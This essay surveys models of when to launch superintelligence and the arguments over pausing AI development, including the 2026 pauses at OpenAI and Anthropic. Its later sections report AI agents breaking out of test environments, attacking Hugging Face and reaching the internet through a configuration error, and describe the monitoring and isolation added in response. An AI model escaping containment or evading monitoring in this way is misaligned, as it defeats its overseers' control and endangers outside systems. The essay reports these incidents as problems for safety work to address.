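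If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year, then under the rule, the launch comes when the risk reaches 19 percent, after about 9.5 years. If the risk falls at 50 percent a year, the wait is about 4.8 years. If it falls at only 1 percent a year, the launch threshold is 69 percent, and the starting risk is already below that, so there is no reason to wait.

Bostrom uses the same formula in his Appendix A but measures progress differently. He takes 50 percent progress to mean that the risk halves every year, which is a continuous rate of 69 percent. His waits are therefore slightly shorter, at 9.4 and 3.9 years. The table applies his method to a starting risk of 50 percent.

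| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If the starting risk is 50 percent, the optimal wait in this model is shorter when safety progress is very slow or very fast. If research cuts the risk by less than about 2.3 percent a year, deaths during the wait outweigh the gain in safety. If it cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, most of the risk is gone within two years. The longest optimal wait is 9.6 years, when research cuts the risk by 7 or 8 percent a year.

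The starting risk matters too. With a yearly cut of 10 percent, people should launch at once if the risk starts at 5 percent, after 8 months if it starts at 20 percent, and after 15.5 years if it starts at 95 percent. The longest waits combine a very high risk with slow progress. At a 95 percent risk and a 1 percent yearly cut, the formula gives 31 years. (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years for this case, which seems to be a copy of the figure for an 80 percent risk.)

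### Caring less about distant years

The basic model treats a year of life in the 34th century as equal to one now. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a 1,400-year life worth about 33 present years and a 40-year life about 18. By his formula, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. Someone facing a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. Discounting matters less when progress is faster. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years, and if it falls by 50 percent a year, the wait hardly changes.

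If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the formula's optimal delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Even if life afterwards were infinitely better, the optimal delay in this case would still be about 3.6 years, because a better life is also a reason to make sure of reaching it.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion with a curve from health economics, on which each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before. With this adjustment, the wait grows from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and people still launch at a 21 percent risk of killing everyone, down from 25 percent.

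### A pause once the system exists

In these calculations, people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom then considers the more realistic case in which nobody can build it yet. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work.

In one scenario, the system is ten years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. After that it falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. The best pause between building the system and launching it is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent or more.

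If people could also speed up the ten years of development, a starting risk of 50 percent would favor building the system as soon as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends heavily on the timetable he assumes. His main table of results for this model includes 44 recommendations to pause, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends. If research didn't speed up once the system existed, most of the reason to build it quickly would disappear.

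In Gan's model, an early pause was better than a late one, because a lab that pauses late keeps a dangerous system running. In Bostrom's main version, the finished system does no harm while researchers study it, which would be a bad assumption for a system that might escape from the developer's computers during testing.

Researchers may also learn how risky the system is as they work on it. Bostrom models this by assuming that the finished system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are crude, since a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten.

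When the system can be tested, the best plan is to launch after it passes enough tests and to keep working on it after it fails. In a scenario where the system is five years away, this plan lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. The pause lasts about 1.1 years if the finished system was nearly safe and 5.5 years if it was almost certain to kill everyone. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

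This is an example of option value, and it favors a delay that ends when a condition is met over one that ends on a fixed date. Bostrom adds that such a delay works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

### How much depends on ending aging

The most questionable input is the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead, the threshold for launching now rather than never would fall from 97 to 33 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait under the stopping rule would be almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the wait would be 74 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead.

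But even a small chance of much longer lives can dominate the answer. If superintelligence has a one in ten chance of ending aging, and people otherwise get 60 years, the average is still 194 years, which puts the threshold at 79 percent.

The treatments could also arrive slowly. Bostrom says AI short of superintelligence won't quickly lower death rates, partly because new medicines have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But his model assumes that death rates drop on the day of the launch. If the drop took 20 years, a successful launch would be worth about 865 years instead of 1,400, and the threshold would fall only to 95 percent. So his conclusion can hold even if the rollout is slow, but it changes a lot if superintelligence can't end aging.

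Bostrom also considers what would happen if everyone became confident that longevity medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Launching superintelligence 50 years from now might then be best, because the wait would expose people to no more risk of death than a ten-year wait does today. One commenter on his paper complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. That seems a fair criticism, because the model's results depend so heavily on the desire for longer lives.

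Another commenter pointed out that some failures could be worse than death, such as a small group using a powerful AI system to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the threshold would drop from 97 to 88 percent. If every failure did, it would drop to just under 50 percent.

### Who is waiting

The best delay also varies from person to person. If the initial risk is 50 percent and each year of delay cuts it by 10 percent, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should set a shorter delay.

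Bostrom rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at 70. That view would favor delay, since old people would gain little from a launch while young people could lose decades of life. One of his reasons is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Many objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concern its decision to count only the life-years of people now alive. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit argued that people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted the discussion, pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, there might be nobody alive today.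 In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom replied that this is only one part of a fuller view, not the view he would endorse all things considered. He also thinks governments behave more as if they served living citizens than everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there aren't any, and this seems right. Someone who cares even a little about humanity's survival has a reason to wait that is missing from the model.

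Bostrom wrote in the same discussion that the person-affecting view would favor developing AI much more slowly if people were safe both individually and as a civilization.

### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, the people alive today are a tiny fraction of those who could ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying space settlement would lose an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 percent of that time. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

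That calculation assumes that humanity survives the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead weighs the risk of launching AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. In this model, the best time to launch is when one more year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the other dangers would lower the chance of surviving that year.

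If the risk from AI falls at a steady rate *g* and the other dangers have a yearly probability *b*, Binder's condition is to launch when the AI risk reaches *b* / (*b* + *g*). This closely resembles Bostrom's rule, but it considers the death of humanity instead of the death of one person. The waits are longer than under Bostrom's rule because extinction is much less likely in any given year than an individual death. The table shows the waits for a starting risk of 50 percent.

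| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Wait if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Wait if research cuts the risk by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 years | 3 months |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 170 years |
| 0.01% | 59 years | 391 years |

The middle row is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which add up to about 9 percent over a century for dangers other than AI. In that row, if the yearly cut is 10 percent, the best delay is 38 years on the impersonal view and 9.4 years on the person-affecting view. If the cut is 1 percent, the best delay is 170 years on the impersonal view, while launching immediately is best on the person-affecting view.

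These delays are long, but far shorter than ten million years, and people still launch before the risk reaches zero. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival have reason to accept larger risks, so better safety methods might only encourage them to launch sooner.

Assuming steady progress over such long periods is optimistic. If safety researchers ran out of useful ideas after 20 years, waiting another century would add danger from other sources with no benefit.

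### Whether AI minds would count

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has objected to using the impersonal argument to justify delaying AI. The argument is strongest for a disaster that leaves the universe empty, such as an asteroid impact, but AI that wiped out humanity might build a civilization of its own. If its members were conscious and their lives went well, anyone impartial between possible beings would have to count them too. The case for delay therefore also depends on assuming that a civilization of AI minds would be worth less than a human one.

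A supporter of delay can answer that AI systems might pursue their goals without being conscious, in which case a universe full of them would contain nobody to benefit. Or they might be conscious and suffer.

Even a small difference in value between a human civilization and one built by AI could justify a long delay. Suppose the AI civilization would be worth 90 percent as much as the human one. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would then save 0.1 percent of the future's value. If that future would last a billion years, the reduction in risk would be worth a delay of a million years.

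This answer works only if the AI civilization would be worth less on average. If it would be worth the same or more, the impersonal view gives no reason to prevent the takeover, and the case for preventing it must rest on something else, such as the interests of the people it would kill. In Bostrom's model, those people's interests usually favor waiting years rather than centuries.

### Wealth against survival

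In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year it is in use. A planner acting on behalf of everyone decides how many years to use it before switching it off.

Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and puts 1 percent of everyone's future at risk, so the planner should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and when it is 3, a quarter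 as much.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction in the top row but only a 4 percent chance in the next row, although the technology is the same in both. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, she never uses AI, because the ratio of growth to risk is then only 5.

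Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which machines do every economically valuable task better than people. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) If AI shares human goals, the economy could grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. If it doesn't, humans may go extinct, either immediately or later. A planner with a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and may prefer not to develop such AI if she can't eliminate that risk.

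The only way they find to overturn this result is to assume that well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. In Jones's example, when γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth. The planner should therefore refuse any one-time gamble with more than a 14 percent chance of extinction, however rich the survivors would be. When γ is 1, there is no such limit, and a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk.

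Growiec and Prettner's main policy conclusion is that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. A government could increase this spending without delaying AI development.

Their planner is much more cautious than Bostrom's patient, largely because the planner stands to gain income while the patient stands to gain healthy years. An extra dollar is worth little to someone who is already rich, but an extra healthy year may be worth nearly as much as the one before. Jones also found that the planner accepts far more risk if AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes. People who disagree about how long to delay AI may therefore be disagreeing about whether it could end aging.

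### Dangers that continue during the wait

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people wait for safer AI. On the person-affecting view, these dangers hardly affect the best delay, because ordinary deaths are so common. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise the average person's yearly chance of dying only from 2.5 to 2.6 percent. On the impersonal view, these dangers account for almost all the harm of waiting. If the chance of extinction from other causes rises from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the wait in the table above falls from 38 years to 17.

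Only the dangers that advanced AI would remove count against delaying it. If people could still fight a nuclear war after advanced AI is launched, the risk of nuclear war is no reason to hurry.

Existing AI may also make the world more dangerous during the wait. Bostrom mentions AI that helps people make biological weapons, swarms of armed drones, and war between rival powers. In a scenario where the system already exists and has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years. A supporter of delay can reply that stronger AI would make many of these threats worse, so delaying it would also limit them.

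Economic growth also affects the other dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which Bostrom summarizes, argues that richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth could therefore shorten the period in which humanity can destroy itself but doesn't yet spend enough to prevent it. If AI drives growth, slowing AI would prolong that period, though the argument is weaker if AI is also the main danger.

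The table shows whether a change in each input lengthens or shortens the worthwhile delay when the other inputs stay close to Bostrom's basic example of a 50 percent starting risk, a 10 percent yearly cut in risk and 1,400 years of life.

| Input | Ten years or more | Less than ten years | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 80 percent or more | 20 to 50 percent | 5 percent or less |
| Yearly cut in the risk | 1 percent, if the starting risk is 95 percent | 3 percent or more | 2 percent or less |
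| Length of life after success | 60 years | 1,400 years | – |
| Longevity medicine without superintelligence | Expected soon | Not expected | – |
| Whose interests count | Future generations, if AI minds would be worth less than people | People now alive, on average | People with nine years or less to live |

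## Whether a delay would hold and be used

All these waiting times apply only if somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that nobody has that much control, because many companies and governments influence the date and want different things. A lab may refuse to wait even two weeks alone, though it would gladly wait two years if everyone else did.

### Why each lab keeps going

Suppose two equally good labs want to build AGI. Each values a safe win of its own at 100, a safe win by the other lab at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both go slowly and 40 percent if both race. If only one races, it always gets there first, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The table gives the average payoffs for these invented numbers, with lab A's first.

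| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, 14 | 36, 36 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 36, although they would get 54 if both slowed down. A law that penalized racing by more than 22 would make slowing down the better choice for each lab, whatever the other did.

Fear of catastrophe also changes the payoffs. If each lab counts a catastrophe as −100 instead of 0, slowing down together is worth 44 to each, and a lab that breaks the agreement gets 40. But if lab A expects lab B to race, it should still race, because racing gives it −4 and slowing down alone gives it −16. Labs that fear a catastrophe this much could keep an agreement without a penalty for breaking it, as long as each could check that the other was keeping it.

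The −4 means that both labs may race toward something they expect to be bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same result in a more general model, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also moves resources from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

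Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It may also make AGI riskier, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size, and a regulator would somehow have to find out which. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Mergers would also concentrate power over AI in fewer hands.

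Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a forerunner of this model, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing, and at 1 the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

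If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's best level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the winning AI is safe 20 percent of the time if the enmity is 1, and 50 percent of the time if the enmity is 0.4. If the leader took more care than this, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that in the 2016 model the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In the payoff table, however, a lab benefits from knowing whether its rival has slowed down. Inspectors may therefore do more good by reporting whether a lab is keeping its promises than how strong its models are.

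### How a delay could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities, and the dangers can't all apply to the same pause. For example, a call for a pause that everyone ignores can't also lead to a permanent ban.

One danger of a delay is that less careful companies or less cooperative governments keep developing AI. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that being first is worth a lot only if the winner can control what it builds. If the first AGI would probably kill everyone, a country gains nothing by building it before a rival does, and it has good reason to convince the rival of this too. Her argument is strong for people who expect disaster, but someone who puts the risk at 5 percent can accept her logic and still want to build AGI first.

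The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Amodei has said that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If so, the United States could delay for a few months without losing its lead, but a delay of several years would need China's agreement. (Gan's 12-month deadline represented the same threat of being overtaken.) TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than that, especially if the question is whether Chinese labs would go on to push the frontier much further themselves.

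Labs could also accumulate computing power during a pause. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a lab would end a two-year training pause with 16 times as much. Its next model might then be several generations ahead, and nobody would have been able to learn from the models in between. A regulator could reduce this risk by raising the training limit in steps after the pause, or by restricting chips too. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, though they would still need some to serve customers.

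A delay could also push work out of sight. If a pause exempted national security, research might shift to military programs, which are more secretive and more focused on destructive uses. Countries might cheat on an international agreement or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies delayed only releases, outsiders would know little about the strongest models.

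Even if everyone complied, companies might spend the delay on paperwork that doesn't address the real risks. Gan's results for a one-year delay depended heavily on how the lab used the year.

Finally, controls could outlast their purpose. Bostrom fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban, or that the powers needed to enforce it could push society toward totalitarianism. Grace mentions that American rules kept vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year, out of human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. This example supports both sides, because it shows that a restriction on something valuable can last for decades, even when perhaps it shouldn't.

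An expiry date would guard against that, but it would also let development restart when nobody had made it safe.

Grace's other examples include human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which hardly any country pursues even though no worldwide agreement forbids them. These examples count against the view that nations always race to build whatever might give them an advantage. But millions of people already pay for AI, while neither of these technologies had that many paying customers when societies decided against it.

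### Calls for delay since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the letter that called for a six-month pause. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. No leading lab announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Within two months, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company xAI that July.

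In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. But the letter also asked for regulators, audits and liability rules, which governments could have started on in 2023 however weak the models were.

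Bostrom worries that people who call for a pause too early will lose credibility when nothing bad happens. So far they don't seem to have lost it. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by AI company employees, has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI.

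Signatories who work at AI companies described the competition problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, wrote that slowing down works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

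Two events that summer persuaded Amodei to go further. AI progress appeared to accelerate, which he attributes mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage.

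His September essay proposes pacing in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
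3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The order makes sense given the payoff table. Labs that fear a catastrophe but distrust each other need a way to check for cheating before they can safely slow down, and evaluators could provide it. OpenAI promised to match the first step. But by December, TheZvi thought neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

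The second step is harder because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei hopes slowing down could give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels.

### The answers from governments and critics

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That charge has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants China to join a safety agreement but also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, so a Chinese official could fairly ask what China would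 gain by agreeing.

The US and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump's November trip to China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover methods of testing advanced models, human control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

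After the trip, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. An incident channel could help prevent a crisis, and shared testing methods might later help inspectors, but none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

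In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Instead he wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one.

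Some critics think this goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, wrote on X that Amodei had thought about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also objected that rules only large labs can afford to follow would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

Others think it does too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). TheZvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Fear of authoritarian states is no reason to oppose a pause that includes them, so Amodei would have to argue against it from AI's benefits and his belief that AI can be made safe. TheZvi finds no explanation for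 that belief in the essay.

### The pauses of 2026

Some labs slowed down in 2026 without a law or an agreement. OpenAI twice stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

| | What stopped | For how long | What the company says it did with the time |
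|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Isolated its research systems and expanded monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Looked for ways its agents could escape and closed them |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 issues |

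The summer pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what changed. The company put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet and began monitoring all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models used tools. Detectors first examine a model's internal activity, and suspicious cases go to automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

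This monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity being monitored, so some of the slowdown continues after the pause. But the pause was only partial. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

The new barriers did not hold for long. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped again, then sent teams of agents to look for other ways out. They found previously unknown flaws in widely shared software, escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on October 1. (A syndicated report dates the incident to September 2, but counting back 11 days from the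 restart gives September 20.)

Two outside groups, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, checked part of this work and found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The finding is useful, but it means that OpenAI's own search missed these vulnerabilities or that they appeared afterward.

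Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its pretraining delay, which it may extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and it put general release of new frontier models on hold, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

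A six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration that worries Amodei. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If progress is twice as fast, a lab would have to stop completely for six weeks out of every twelve to average its old pace. Anthropic didn't stop completely, since it could still improve the models it had already trained.

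Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could have seen the delay. Only the company knew when it had planned to start pretraining, and it alone decides when its security is good enough. The strongest evidence that the delay happened is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have had serious legal consequences.

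Meanwhile, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models 48 days later, on November 9. Release dates only roughly indicate when a company finishes a model, but these suggest that the waiting period Amodei wants from Congress could matter much more than the 14 days he has adopted. Under a 60-day rule, a new model might go on sale before its predecessor could help with research.

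It is too early to say whether rivals gained. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and says the last one leads a ranking of coding agents. But Anthropic had planned only to begin pretraining its next model in November, so that model would not have been ready to compete with them even without the delay. Any advantage to Google from the delay would appear in 2027. An earlier case may be a better test. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

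These few short pauses, known mainly from the companies' own accounts, suggest that a lab can find and fix many specific security problems in a few weeks once it makes them a priority. It is less clear whether those repairs needed a pause, since a company could also hire more security staff and keep training. None of the reported work produced a law or better public explanations of AI decisions.

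### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The accidents that led to railway brakes and British speed limits suggest that governance matures only after harm. The best-known counterexample comes from biology. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

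In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments of this kind. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called an international meeting. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them researchers, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger.

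Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter, and loosened them from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

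So in this case governance matured during a delay without an accident to force it, and the controls did not become a permanent ban. The delay covered only particular experiments, while other biology continued. In that respect it resembled Amodei's waiting period more than a pause on frontier AI.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research was easier to keep than a delay in AI would be, partly because the field was small and no industry was yet selling its products. The NIH also paid for much of the American research and could withdraw a laboratory's money if it broke the guidelines, which is the kind of penalty that ends the race in the payoff table. The experts knew what safety measures they had to produce, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria, and engineers and biologists could develop and test them. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable AI system is safe.

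The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda, and the guidelines didn't bind private companies. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to those companies but passed none. Even in this favorable case, the delay produced technical rules from a funding agency but no new law.

Time alone was not enough for the EU, which postponed its rules on high-risk AI despite having two years to prepare. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, had asked a specific agency for a specific document, and many of the scientists waiting for it couldn't resume their own experiments until they had agreed on precautions. A delay in AI development would give companies a similar reason to help write the standards only if they couldn't resume work until the standards existed.
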